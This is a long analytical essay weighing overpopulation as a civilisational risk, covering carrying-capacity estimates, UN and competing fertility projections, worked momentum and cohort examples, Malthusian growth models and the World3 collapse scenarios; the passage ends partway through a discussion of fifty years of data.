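# Overpopulation as a civilisational risk: whether to act before the problem is acute

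## What overpopulation means and what has to be decided

Human overpopulation means having more people than an environment can sustain over the long term, given how much they consume and the technology they use. The term applies to an island or a country as well as to the planet. About one billion people were alive in the early nineteenth century, and the United Nations estimates that 8.3 billion are alive now. People feared that growth must end in famine or ruin even before the population reached one billion. Measures that change birth rates take decades to change the number of people, so a government or charity that waits for proof may start too late. If it starts early, it may spend its money, or interfere in people's families, to prevent something that was never going to happen.

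### Why a large population need not be an overpopulated one

Ehrlich and Holdren (1971), a biologist and a physicist, called density "a poor measure of population pressure" and argued that population, resource use and environmental damage should be considered together. They later expressed this relation as I = P × A × T. Environmental impact (I) is the number of people (P), times consumption per person (A, for affluence), times the damage technology does per unit of consumption (T). Ten million people who each consume ten units do as much damage as a hundred million who each consume one, if they use the same technology. The formula is crude because the three factors affect one another (richer people tend to have fewer children, for instance), but it shows why population size alone is not enough to establish overpopulation.

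The richest tenth of people account for about half of the world's resource use and the poorer half for less than a tenth, according to Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. On those figures, the average person in the richest tenth uses about 25 times as much as the average person in the poorer half. Most countries whose populations are still growing fast are poor.

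The philosopher Philip Cafaro proposes a test for overpopulation in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied* (2026). He considers the world overpopulated if people are degrading ecosystems in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations, or are displacing wild species so thoroughly as to threaten a mass extinction. The unprecedented number of people must also be part of the cause, and a smaller population would have to make avoiding the damage significantly more likely. He concludes that the world already meets the test. The definition explicitly combines facts with values, and a reader who cares only about human welfare can drop the clause on wild species and keep the rest.

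Cafaro's opponents mostly accept that eight billion people cannot keep living as they do now. They disagree over which term of the formula can be changed. "Ecomodernists" expect better technology to reduce impact, and "ecosocialists" want the rich to consume less as well. Cafaro answers that no society has yet been willing to cut affluence or rein in technology on the scale required, whereas fertility has fallen almost everywhere. One early critic told him that a worldwide movement for smaller populations was no more likely than a revolt against consumption.

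Cafaro's test for overpopulation is clear, but it is too easily met to guide someone deciding how to spend a limited budget. Reducing the population could make climate damage less likely and still be slower and more expensive than building cleaner power stations. Even if the world is overpopulated in Cafaro's sense, we would still have to compare these remedies.

### Births, deaths and growth

Demographers measure childbearing by the total fertility rate, which is the average number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Swiaczny puts the world figure at about four in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 today. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1 in low-mortality countries and about 2.2 worldwide. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have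 children.

World fertility is therefore close to replacement, yet the population still grows by about seventy million a year. The main reason is population momentum, the growth that continues after fertility falls to replacement because large young generations have not yet had children. Momentum also works in reverse. Where fertility stays below replacement long enough, the generations of potential parents shrink and the population goes into sustained decline, which is called depopulation.

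The demographic transition is a society's shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. In the classic sequence, death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and birth rates follow. Population grows fast in the interval, and growth slows once birth rates fall too. Not every society follows this order. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’*, point to places where fertility fell first, and to the weak link between fertility and income. The Indian state of Kerala had modest incomes but a total fertility rate of about 1.8 in 1991, which researchers widely credit to schooling, public health services and the position of women. Saudi Arabia was far richer, but its rate averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000.

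### Carrying capacity

Carrying capacity is the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely, given a technology and a level of consumption. Sailors used the term in the 1840s for the weight of cargo a ship could safely take (Casey 2021), and wildlife managers borrowed it later. The term suits ships and deer, but in *How many people can the Earth support?*, Cohen (2017) calls it "a specious metaphor" for human beings, because people choose what to eat, what to grow and how to grow it. He notes that the world's annual cereal harvest of about 2.5 billion tonnes held enough food energy for ten to twelve billion people, but in 2015–16 only 43 per cent of it went to feed humans directly. Animals ate another 36 per cent and the rest went to industry and other uses, so a change of diet alone changes the number of people the Earth can support by billions.

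The published estimates of how many people Earth can support are consistent with that. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek proposed 13.4 billion in 1679. Later figures run from under one billion to more than a thousand billion, and the spread has widened over time, whereas estimates of a constant of nature tend to converge. Cohen's *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* cites a 2004 review of 94 estimates with a median of 7.7 billion and, assuming the technology of the day, bounds of 0.65 billion and 98 billion.

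Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, used only the record of population size, with no assumptions about food or energy. For each year since 1800, they calculated the growth rate r, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the next year's population to that year's, and compared it with the population N. The growth rate rose with population until the late 1940s, but from 1962 it fell as population increased, roughly in a straight line, r = a − bN. Growth stops when r is zero, at N = a/b, which gives their estimate of the maximum population, 11.7 to 12.4 billion, reached between 2067 and 2076. For the "sustainable" population, they took 2.5 billion, the size at which growth was fastest in the earlier phase.

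The biologist Phillip Haubrock objected that a falling growth rate is simply a result of the demographic transition. Bradshaw and colleagues replied that the transition describes events without explaining them, and that smaller families may be one of the ways environmental limits take effect. They also agreed that "sustainable" capacity depends partly on value judgements. Haubrock's objection is stronger than their reply. The line would look the same if parents had stopped wanting large families for reasons unrelated to scarcity, as seems to have happened in Kerala, which Bradshaw and colleagues themselves use as an example. They say there are also too many people according to separate estimates based on humanity's ecological footprint. If so, their argument has to rest on those estimates and on the standard of living they assume.

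### Hardship, collapse and extinction

In debates about overpopulation, "disaster" can mean local hardship, civilisational collapse or extinction. Local hardship is hunger, poverty or ruined land in particular places. Civilisational collapse is a lasting breakdown of the institutions and living standards of most of the world, and a civilisational risk is a danger of lasting damage on that scale. Extinction, the death of every human being, falls under existential risk, which also covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Arguments about population tend to start with evidence of local hardship and end with a conclusion about collapse or extinction.

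Hunger shows why hardship is poor evidence of coming collapse. Around 2017, by the figures in Cohen, 156 million children under five were stunted, meaning that chronic malnutrition had left them permanently short for their age. Someone who saw only those children might well have concluded that the world was running out of food. Yet between about 1970 and 2017, while the population doubled from 3.7 to 7.5 billion, the number of chronically undernourished people fell from 940 million to under 800 million, or from about a quarter of humanity to about a tenth. The trend can turn, and Bradshaw and colleagues report that undernutrition rose by some 30 per cent between 2017 and 2021. But a claim about collapse needs evidence about the whole system: harvests, trade, states that can no longer govern. Even mass death in one region is not enough. The same authors count at least 27 events since 1800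 that each killed a million people or more, the Chinese famine among them, and the world's population grew throughout. (Population is only a rough gauge of civilisation, of course. Numbers can rise while institutions decay.)

Extinction would require a much greater loss of life. Cohen supposes, for the sake of argument, that the Earth could support at most one billion people during an ice age. Falling to that level from today's population would mean losing seven people in every eight, which is worse than anything in recorded history, but it would still leave about as many people as were alive in the early 1800s. Overpopulation is also unlikely to kill everyone because the pressure eases as numbers fall. Extinction would need an additional cause, such as a war, a pandemic, or environmental damage that continues by itself after most people are gone, and hungry villages are not evidence for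 any of these.

### From Malthus to the fear of decline

The modern worry about overpopulation begins with Malthus, an English clergyman. His *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that unchecked population grows in a geometrical ratio (1, 2, 4, 8) and food only in an arithmetical one (1, 2, 3, 4), so population must eventually outgrow the food supply. The idea became prominent again after the Second World War. The United Nations set up a Population Commission in 1946. Twenty years later, the economist Austin Robinson wrote in his introduction to a reprint of Malthus that the essay was still "a tract for the times". *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was already lost, and in 1972 a commission on population advised President Nixon that the US population should stop growing.

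By then fertility was falling in much of the world, and the politics shifted too. According to the UN Population Division's summary, the programme that governments adopted at the 1994 population conference in Cairo affirmed the right of couples and individuals to decide freely how many children to have. The populations of 63 countries and territories, including China, Japan and Russia, have begun to shrink, and the UN expects the world population to peak in the 2080s. Many governments now want more births. In *Discounting Demographic Realities* (2026), the demographer Joseph Chamie complains that they are trying to restore the age structure of the mid-twentieth century when they should be adapting to a new one. Others still worry about overpopulation. At a geosciences conference in May, Keegan argued for a much smaller world population in *Gently easing population to 4 billion by 2200 would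 help people, and nature* (2026).

### What a funder has to decide

Preventive work starts before a harm occurs and aims to make it less likely or less severe. Reactive work starts once the harm is under way. Breeding drought-tolerant crops is preventive, and shipping grain into a famine is reactive. Either kind can be policy, which changes what people do, or research, which changes what they know. Research commits a funder to much less than policy does. Unlike a law on family size, better census data for sub-Saharan Africa, where recent local counts are often missing, would be useful whether the population grew or shrank.

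Cohen defends early action by comparing it to a seatbelt, which he fastens although he does not expect a crash. The comparison is fair for measures that, like a seatbelt, are cheap, harmless and easy to undo. Contraception comes close to meeting that description. By Cohen's figures, more than 200 million women want no more children for now but lack modern contraception, and helping them would be worthwhile even if the larger danger would never have arrived anyway. Anyone proposing costlier or more intrusive measures needs a stronger case and has to answer six questions.

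1. **Will the problem arrive?** Forecasts of population are only part of the answer, because consumption and technology will change as well.
2. **How bad would it be?** Hardship in some regions, collapse and extinction justify very different efforts.
3. **How much does distant harm count?** Most of the people at risk are not yet born, and some of the proposed remedies would mean that fewer of them ever are.
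4. **What measures work?** A measure has to reduce the harm itself, at a tolerable cost and without abuse.
5. **Is it better to act now or wait?** Starting early allows for the lead time, the years between beginning a measure and its taking effect. Waiting brings better information.
6. **Who will pay?** The main beneficiaries cannot yet vote or donate.

The same questions apply to other dangers that may be decades away, including engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence. Some sceptics have compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

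The expected benefit of a measure is roughly the product of the first four answers: the probability of the harm, its size, the weight the funder gives to people that far in the future, and the share of the harm that the measure would prevent. If any of these is zero, the case for the measure fails, but a low probability alone does not defeat it when the harm is very large. The funder must then subtract the measure's cost and any damage it does to people now alive. That damage is more certain than the benefit, and it can be severe if the measure is a compulsory limit on births.

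## Forecasting whether the problem will arrive

Demographers can say a good deal about whether overpopulation will become a problem in the next thirty years. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2056 is already alive, so much of the forecast depends on counting people and estimating how many will die. Forecasts for later decades depend more and more on how many children people not yet born will have, and these forecasts diverge. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Two economists argued this year for a peak near 9 billion, around 2056.

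### How demographers project a population

Most projections use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The demographer starts with a table of the population by age and sex and then works through one year at a time:

1. Multiply the number of people at each age by the share who will survive the year, and move the survivors up to the next age.
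2. Add the people who move in and subtract those who leave.
3. Multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate at that age, and add up the births.
4. Divide the births into boys and girls (about 105 to 100), take off the infants who die, and enter the rest at age zero.
5. Repeat for the next year.

Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30, of whom 99.9 per cent survive the year and a tenth give birth. Leaving migration aside, next year it will have 99,900 women aged 31 and 10,000 babies born to this group. A national projection repeats that calculation for every age, and the UN does this for 237 countries and areas.

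Population projections go wrong because the starting count is wrong or because birth, death or migration rates change in ways the demographer did not expect, not because of the arithmetic. These errors can be harmful, since governments act on the results. Alarming projections helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy.

### Momentum in a population of seven

A small example shows why a population keeps growing after its fertility falls. Seven people are divided into three 25-year age groups: four children and young adults, two middle-aged people and one old person. Everyone lives to 75. People have their children while in the middle group, and until now each generation has been twice the size of the one before.

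Suppose fertility falls overnight to replacement in a population of four young people, two middle-aged people and one old person. Over the next 25 years the old person dies, the two middle-aged people grow old, and the four young people reach middle age and have four children. There are now four young, four middle-aged and two old people, or ten in total. After another 25 years there are four in each group, and the population stays at twelve. It has grown by 71 per cent since fertility reached replacement, because the large young generation had yet to have its children and the older generations were small.

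| Years after the change | Fertility stays at twice replacement | Fertility falls to replacement | Fertility falls to three-quarters of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 28 | 12 | 9.3 |
| 75 | 56 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 112 | 12 | 5.2 |

The right-hand column is the closest to the world's present position, although fertility falls far more abruptly in it. Fertility is below replacement from the start, but the population still grows for fifty years before losing a quarter of its people in a single generation. Anyone who watched only the total population would notice the change in fertility half a century late.

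The size at which the population settles depends on when fertility recovers. If fertility returns to replacement after one generation at three-quarters of that level, the example population settles at nine people. After two generations it settles at 6.75, and after three at about five. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) carried the cohort-component method past 2100 and found that any stable size the world population eventually reaches also depends on when fertility starts to rise again. Few other researchers had projected that far, and none had quantified a rebound.

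### The doomsday equation of 1960

It is possible to forecast population without any of this, by fitting a curve to past totals and extending it. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot did so in the journal *Science*. They arrived at

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 the denominator shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. The decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026. Malthus had feared famine, but von Foerster took it that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed, and on that he was broadly right, as DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, points out. People would instead be "squeezed to death".

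An ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity, because it always takes the same time to double. Under von Foerster's formula, the population doubles each time the number of years left before it becomes infinite falls by half. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the first doubling would take about 34 years, the next about 17, and the one after that about 8. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into the 67 years.

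| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

In 2000, forty years after publication, the formula's population figure was only about 12 per cent too high, but the real growth rate was about 1.3 per cent, roughly a third of what the formula required. A failing forecast can look fairly accurate when checked against population alone, because errors in a growth rate take decades to build up in the total, so the growth rate is the better place to look for signs of failure.

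The formula assumed that the growth rate would keep rising in almost exact proportion to the population, so that twice as many people would grow twice as fast. This described the past fairly well, but in the record that Bradshaw and colleagues used, the relationship had reversed by 1962, two years after the formula appeared.

A cohort-component projection would have exposed the formula's flaw, because it calculates births from the number of women of childbearing age. These women make up about a quarter of humanity. For the population to grow by 14 per cent in 2020, as the formula implies, each of them would have needed to give birth more than once every two years, even if nobody died. For the start of 2026, the formula gives a population of 205 billion that would more than double within the year.

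Bradshaw and colleagues also calculated their maximum of about 12 billion from a line fitted to population totals. Their figure is far more plausible than von Foerster's, but no one can tell from the totals alone whether the relationship will hold for another forty years.

### The UN's projection and its 80 per cent

The United Nations (2024) projected that the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. No newer edition has replaced these projections. The UN Population Division still featured the 2024 edition on its website this September, and dpa-AFX gives 10.3 billion as the current forecast.

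The UN deals with uncertainty in two ways. It publishes low and high variants, in which women in every country eventually have half a child fewer or half a child more than in the main projection. These show how much depends on fertility, but they don't include probabilities. To estimate probabilities, UN statisticians generate many possible futures for each country's fertility and life expectancy, using past changes to judge how much these might vary. The 2024 edition is the first to treat migration the same way. The statisticians run each future through the cohort-component method and count how often a given result appears.

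*World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent. A decade earlier, the UN put it at around 30 per cent. New evidence can justify a change that large, and births in several of the most populous countries did fall faster than expected, but the change is still a reason for caution about the 80 per cent. That figure measures the uncertainty within the UN's model, given its data, and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong about how people behave at fertility rates no large population has had before. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that a separate study in the journal *Demography* also found a peak likely before 2100. This adds a little support, though researchers working from similar records can share the same mistakes.

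The UN's projection of world population in 2100 rose from about 10.9 billion in the edition before 2015 to 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition, then fell to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition. The earliest figure is inferred from the UN's statement that its 2024 projection is 700 million lower than it anticipated a decade earlier. The UN's critics point to the fall since 2015. If forecasters keep revising in one direction, their next revision is likely to go the same way, but starting the comparison in 2015 favours the critics' case because it leaves out the earlier rise.

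### The case for a peak in the 2050s

The strongest challenge to the UN comes from *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), a paper by economists at the University of Pennsylvania and Northwestern University. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the UN puts world fertility in 2026 at 2.23, based on 132.5 million births. The economists adjusted for recent registrations and got at most 2.19. They estimate worldwide replacement fertility at about 2.20, so humanity may have fallen below replacement this year for the first time. They concede that the gap is within measurement error and consider the direction of the trend more important.

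Their main evidence is a comparison of UN birth projections with registered births. It covers 37 countries with more than a million people and birth registration that the UN rates at least 90 per cent complete, according to Chip's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026). *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that those countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. Turkey shows a similar gap. The UN expects about 1,046,000 births there in 2026, but Turkey's statistics office counted only 895,374 in 2025, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*.

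That evidence is best for the countries that contribute least to population growth. The 37 countries together had 1.65 million fewer births than the UN projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent, so the UN had projected about 17.7 million births for them, or roughly an eighth of the world's total. India cannot be among them, since the UN expects 23 million births there alone. India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo together account for nearly a third of the births the UN expects this year.

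Registration records can also undercount births, though this probably does not explain most of the shortfall. A system that misses one birth in ten could produce a shortfall of about this size, and late registration makes the count for the most recent year too low. But a country's registration system rarely gets worse year after year, and in Singapore, where records are excellent, the total fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade.

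Fertility estimates can be uncertain even for a well-studied country such as Mexico. Crónica's *¿Se está desplomando la fecundidad en México?* (2026) compares two surveys by the national statistics institute, which put fertility at 1.60 in the 2023 survey and 1.23 in the 2025 survey. Part of the difference is timing, because the earlier survey averaged 2020 to 2022 and the later one covered 2024. Women also described their own births in the 2023 survey, whereas in 2025 one member of a household could answer for the others and might forget a birth or prefer not to mention it. The gap was widest among teenagers, whose birth rate was 46 per thousand in one survey and 20 in the other, and it almost vanished among women in their late thirties. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's figure for Mexico in 2025 is 1.51. If estimates for one country can differ by more than a third of a child per woman,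 nobody can say in which year world fertility fell below 2.20.

Estimates for the world already fall below, on and above that line. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau.

More importantly, the missing births explain very little of the gap between 9 billion and 10.3 billion. Lowering world fertility from 2.23 to 2.19 removes about 2.4 million births a year, or some 70 million people over thirty years. The rest of the gap must come from differences in how forecasters expect fertility to change. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), a preprint that compares several projections, makes the general point that they differ both in their starting points and in the change they project, and a reader cannot tell from the results alone which is responsible.

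Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to keep falling because they see no sign of it stopping. They separated each country's fertility record since 1950 into a part common to all countries and a national trend. The common part peaked in 1978, and 219 of the 236 national trends point downwards, with none levelling off, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The steepest falls are in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the groups forecasters had relied on to keep the average up. In 2025 the fertility rate was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

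Fertility can fall sharply even if most women have as many children as before. If, among 100 women, 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four, the average is 1.8. If instead 26 have none, 23 have one, 46 have two and 5 have three, the average falls to 1.3, although about three-quarters of the women have the same number of children as before. If a modest change in behaviour can lower the average by half a child within a few years, a modest change in the other direction could raise it again.

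The fall in fertility has not levelled off yet, but it must eventually. The average country in the two economists' data loses about 0.062 births per woman each year. If world fertility fell at that pace for thirty years, it would drop from 2.19 to about 0.3, which nobody expects. Von Foerster made the same sort of mistake in the other direction by extrapolating population growth, and the economists avoid it by using judgement. Sawyer (2026), in *New Paper*, reposted the conclusion of the economists' August draft, in which they guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1.5 in Northern Europe. They expect a small rebound when women who have postponed having children have them, since postponement temporarily lowers the yearly rate even if women end up with as many children as before. Beyond that, they say they do not know what will happen, and that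 artificial intelligence or changes in the population's makeup could alter everything.

Other forecasts fall between the two positions or above them. The Week (2024) reported that University of Washington researchers expected a peak of about 9.5 billion. The Census Bureau's forecast is the highest, at 10.9 billion people in 2100. According to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), the bureau expects 10.23 billion in 2060, about when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to start shrinking.

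| Projection | Population | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UN, low variant | 8.95 billion | peak in 2053 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | peak about 2056 |
| University of Washington | about 9.5 billion | peak in 2061 |
| UN, main projection | 10.3 billion | peak in the mid-2080s |
| US Census Bureau | 10.9 billion | figure for 2100 |

The economists' projected peak is almost the same as the one in the UN's low variant, so the dispute is over about half a child per woman. The registration data are a good reason to expect the UN to lower its figures again, but they do not show where fertility will stop falling. A funder could reasonably plan for a peak between 9 and 10.3 billion and treat the Census Bureau's figure as a serious possibility.

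Even the highest of these projections has the population growing by less than a third from today's 8.3 billion, whereas it doubled between 1970 and 2017. If consumption per person rose by only 1 per cent a year, consumption per person would be about 80 per cent higher in sixty years, compared with the 24 per cent growth the UN expects for population. Most of the extra pressure on the environment would then come from affluence, the A in Ehrlich and Holdren's formula, unless technology offset it.

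### Could the counts be missing people?

All these projections start from a population count that may be too low. Rural people are the hardest to reach because they may live far from a road, in settlements missing from census maps, and some have good reasons to avoid officials. The UN's 2024 projections draw on 1,910 censuses, according to the IISD, but these are little help in a district that enumerators last visited twenty years ago. Birth records are also incomplete. According to a figure cited in *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective*, only 77 per cent of births across 194 countries are registered.

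If official counts have missed five rural people for every hundred they recorded, and the women among those missed have four children each, the UN's projected population peak would be nearer 10.8 billion than 10.3 billion. World fertility would be about 2.29 children per woman instead of 2.2, a difference more than twice as large as the downward adjustment that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick make. Errors of this kind could easily change the date at which world fertility falls below replacement.

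Census undercounts would be much less likely to make a growing population look like a shrinking one. If every census misses the same share of people, the official total is too low but the growth rate is still correct. To hide a rising population behind a falling growth rate, enumerators would have to miss a larger share each time, in nearly all the countries where fertility is falling. Some counts are also too high, because local officials have an incentive to exaggerate where money or parliamentary seats depend on the headcount.

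Undercounting is also weaker evidence of overpopulation than it looks, because the uncounted people are already being fed. If there are 8.7 billion people instead of 8.3 billion, the present harvest supports 400 million more than estimated, although it may support some of them very badly. Undercounting does the most harm locally, because a government that plans for half the real number of villagers will build half the wells and clinics they need.

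### Will large families restore growth?

There is also an evolutionary reason to doubt a lasting decline. Some people want large families, and their children may inherit that preference through genes or upbringing. If they do, people who want large families will make up a growing share of each generation, and average fertility should eventually rise again.

The argument holds if children follow their parents closely enough. Suppose 95 of every 100 people belong to a majority that shrinks by a quarter each generation, and five belong to a minority that grows by half. If all the children keep to their parents' ways, the total population over successive generations is 100, 79, 65, 57, 55 and 61. The decline ends after about a century, and the population then grows again because of the minority.

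But if a third of the minority's children adopt the majority's smaller families, and nobody joins from outside, the minority's 50% growth per generation falls to zero. If two-fifths leave, the minority shrinks by a tenth each generation, and the whole population keeps declining, though more slowly. So showing that people from large families tend to have more children than average is not enough. The factor by which the minority would grow each generation if no children left, multiplied by the share of children who stay, has to remain above one for centuries.

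Recent history suggests that high birth rates usually do not last. Mexican women had about seven children each in the early 1970s, and by 1990–95 the rate was 3.06, according to Crónica. Many mothers of the early 1990s had grown up in those large families and chose to have fewer than half as many children. Birth rates have also fallen, at different speeds, in most of the world. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that only very religious societies will sustain a rate as high as 1.8, which is still below replacement.

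A few communities do meet the condition. The Amish have large families, and most of their children stay. But there are few Amish, and a small population takes a long time to become a large one. A community of half a million that doubled every twenty years would need about 220 years to reach a billion, even if its fertility and retention never fell. Inherited fertility is a fair objection to forecasts that extend today's decline to human extinction, but it gives a funder very little reason to expect an overcrowded planet this century.

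### Growth that is already under way

A peak in world population would not relieve every country at the same time. According to dpa-AFX, the UN expects 126 countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia, to keep growing until at least 2054, and the populations of Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo to about double between 2024 and 2054. China's population could fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times. That decline would not ease pressure on Kinshasa's water supply, though migration and trade may spread some of the demand for resources across countries.

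Those doublings are much more certain than any forecast of the world's population peak, because most of the parents have already been born. In the population of seven, continued high fertility adds seven people in the first 25 years. An overnight fall to replacement fertility still adds three, and no real programme works that fast. Funding contraception or girls' schooling in Nigeria will therefore probably have most of its effect on numbers after 2050, and Nigerians will need more classrooms, clinics and water well before then.

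## Testing the claim that more people would bring collapse

If the UN is right, the populations of Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo will about double between 2024 and 2054. Whether people there become poorer as a result depends on what happens to production when more of them share the same land. Malthus thought production could not keep up. Economists can put the core of his argument in one line:

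income per head = A(X/N)^α

N is the number of people, and X is the fixed supply of land and other natural resources. A is technology, meaning how much people can produce from a given amount of land and labour. The exponent α (alpha) lies between zero and one, and is larger where production depends more on land.

If α is one-third, doubling the population, N, halves the land per person and multiplies income per head by the cube root of a half, or 0.79, a fall of about 21 per cent. Technology, A, has to improve by 26 per cent to cancel the loss. Where most people farm and have few other ways to earn a living, α may be nearer two-thirds. Doubling the population then cuts income per head by 37 per cent, and technology has to improve by 59 per cent to make up for it.

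Crowding is a minor worry for the world on average, but a serious one for fast-growing places such as Kinshasa. Growth from 8.3 billion people to the UN's peak of 10.3 billion would lower world income per head by about 7 per cent if technology stood still and α were one-third. Technological improvement of 0.12 per cent a year over sixty years would offset that. A country whose population doubles in thirty years needs improvement of about 0.8 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if α is two-thirds, to keep income per head from falling.

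Malthus also assumed that people who can feed more children will have more. Population then grows until income falls back to the subsistence level, s, settling at N = X(A/s)^(1/α). With α at one-third the exponent is three, so doubling A eventually produces eight times as many people, each as poor as before. This part of the theory has failed in most of the world, because parents had fewer children as they grew richer. Even where it holds, the formula implies lasting poverty. A sudden collapse requires a further assumption, such as damage that shrinks X or a long delay before people respond to scarcity.

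### When scarcity and numbers improve technology

The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued, contrary to Malthus, that population growth leads farmers to produce more food. In her account, farmers with plenty of land can leave most of it fallow, but crowding forces them to adopt more laborious methods, such as manuring, irrigation and growing several crops a year. The American economist Julian Simon made a similar argument about resources in general. He argued that scarcity raises prices, high prices reward anyone who finds a substitute, and a larger population contains more people who might find one.

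On both accounts, technology (A) depends on population (N). Suppose technology improves in proportion to N^φ. Income per head then varies as N^(φ−α). If α is one-third and φ is 0.2, doubling the population lowers income per head by 9 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if technology did not respond to population. If φ is greater than α, a larger population raises income per head.

The nineteenth and early twentieth centuries fit the views of Boserup and Simon. From 1800 to 1949, population grew faster as it got larger, which Bradshaw and colleagues attribute to technology and better living conditions. But this pattern does not establish a value for φ. Population may have grown because of inventions that had little to do with its size, and people were also drawing on a store of energy in fossil fuels that no earlier generation had used on that scale.

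The gains from having more inventors also spread more widely than the loss of land per person. A vaccine or a new variety of maize can benefit people anywhere, while the village where the children are born has less land for each person. Simon could therefore be right about the world as a whole even if Malthus is right about a particular district.

### How The Limits to Growth produces a collapse

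A large store of resources can hide a limit until it is too late to adjust gently. On an imaginary island, a forest holds at most 100 units of wood and regrows 10 units each generation. Five families live there, each using one unit per generation, and their number doubles every generation. The first two generations use no more wood than regrows. The third, with 20 families, leaves the forest at 90 units, and the fourth, with 40, leaves it at 60. The fifth generation has 80 families but only 70 units of wood, including regrowth, even though the forest was more than half full when that generation began. Afterwards, the regrowth can support only ten families.

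Meadows, Randers and Meadows (1972) applied this kind of reasoning to the world in *The Limits to Growth*, a book for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents in turn, and more factories make it possible to build still more factories. Hunger, pollution and depletion slow growth, but only after a delay, so population and industry overshoot the level the environment can support. The overshoot damages the environment, which lowers that level.

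In the best-known scenario, the "standard run", industry uses up the best ores and fuels first. It then has to put a growing share of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for farming, health care and replacing worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, then food production falls, and finally the death rate rises and the population declines.

*The Limits to Growth* is famous as a warning about population, but in one of its simulations industry collapsed even though population had stopped growing. Meadows and colleagues set births equal to deaths from 1975. With the number of people fixed, income per head rose faster than before until resources ran out. Stopping the growth of capital while population kept rising did not prevent collapse either. Stopping both prevented the worst of it, although resource shortages later reduced output.

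To get a run without collapse, they also had to cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 values, protect the soil, and shift spending from manufactured goods to food and services. The population in that run was only slightly larger than in the early 1970s, and its average income was about half that of the United States at the time.

The Limits to Growth then tested a gentler version, in which couples wanted two children on average and had perfect birth control. When this began in 2000 instead of 1975, the simulated world broke down before 2100. It used about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it would have in 125 years under the earlier start. This is a strong argument for acting early if World3 has roughly the right amount of resources, but its builders had to guess that amount.

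The critics attacked that guess, among other things. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Herrington records that Randers, who co-wrote the book, later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. But doubling the resources in World3 doesn't avoid a collapse. Industry runs for longer, until pollution brings it down rather than a shortage of resources.

Economists complained that the World3 model had no prices, so nothing in it encouraged people to save or replace scarce materials. Robert Solow expected that rising prices would also lead the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. Herrington replies that no country fully taxes the damage from pollution and depletion, and that fossil fuel subsidies equal 6.5 per cent of world output. Her reply works for carbon dioxide, because nobody owns the atmosphere and charges for its use. It is much weaker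 for copper, because copper has owners who profit from charging more when it becomes scarce.

*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy*, a political critique released as a preprint in April 2026, argues that the design of the World3 scenarios makes every growth-based path, capitalist or socialist, end in collapse. Its claim is slightly too strong for later versions of the model, in which very rapid technical progress leads to a moderate decline. But its claim is right that the collapse follows largely from assumptions the modellers chose, so those assumptions need independent evidence.

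### Fifty years of data

Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. For each variable, she looked for the scenario closest to the data in both level and rate of change. When scenarios tied, she counted the variable for each of them. For two variables, no scenario came close enough to count.

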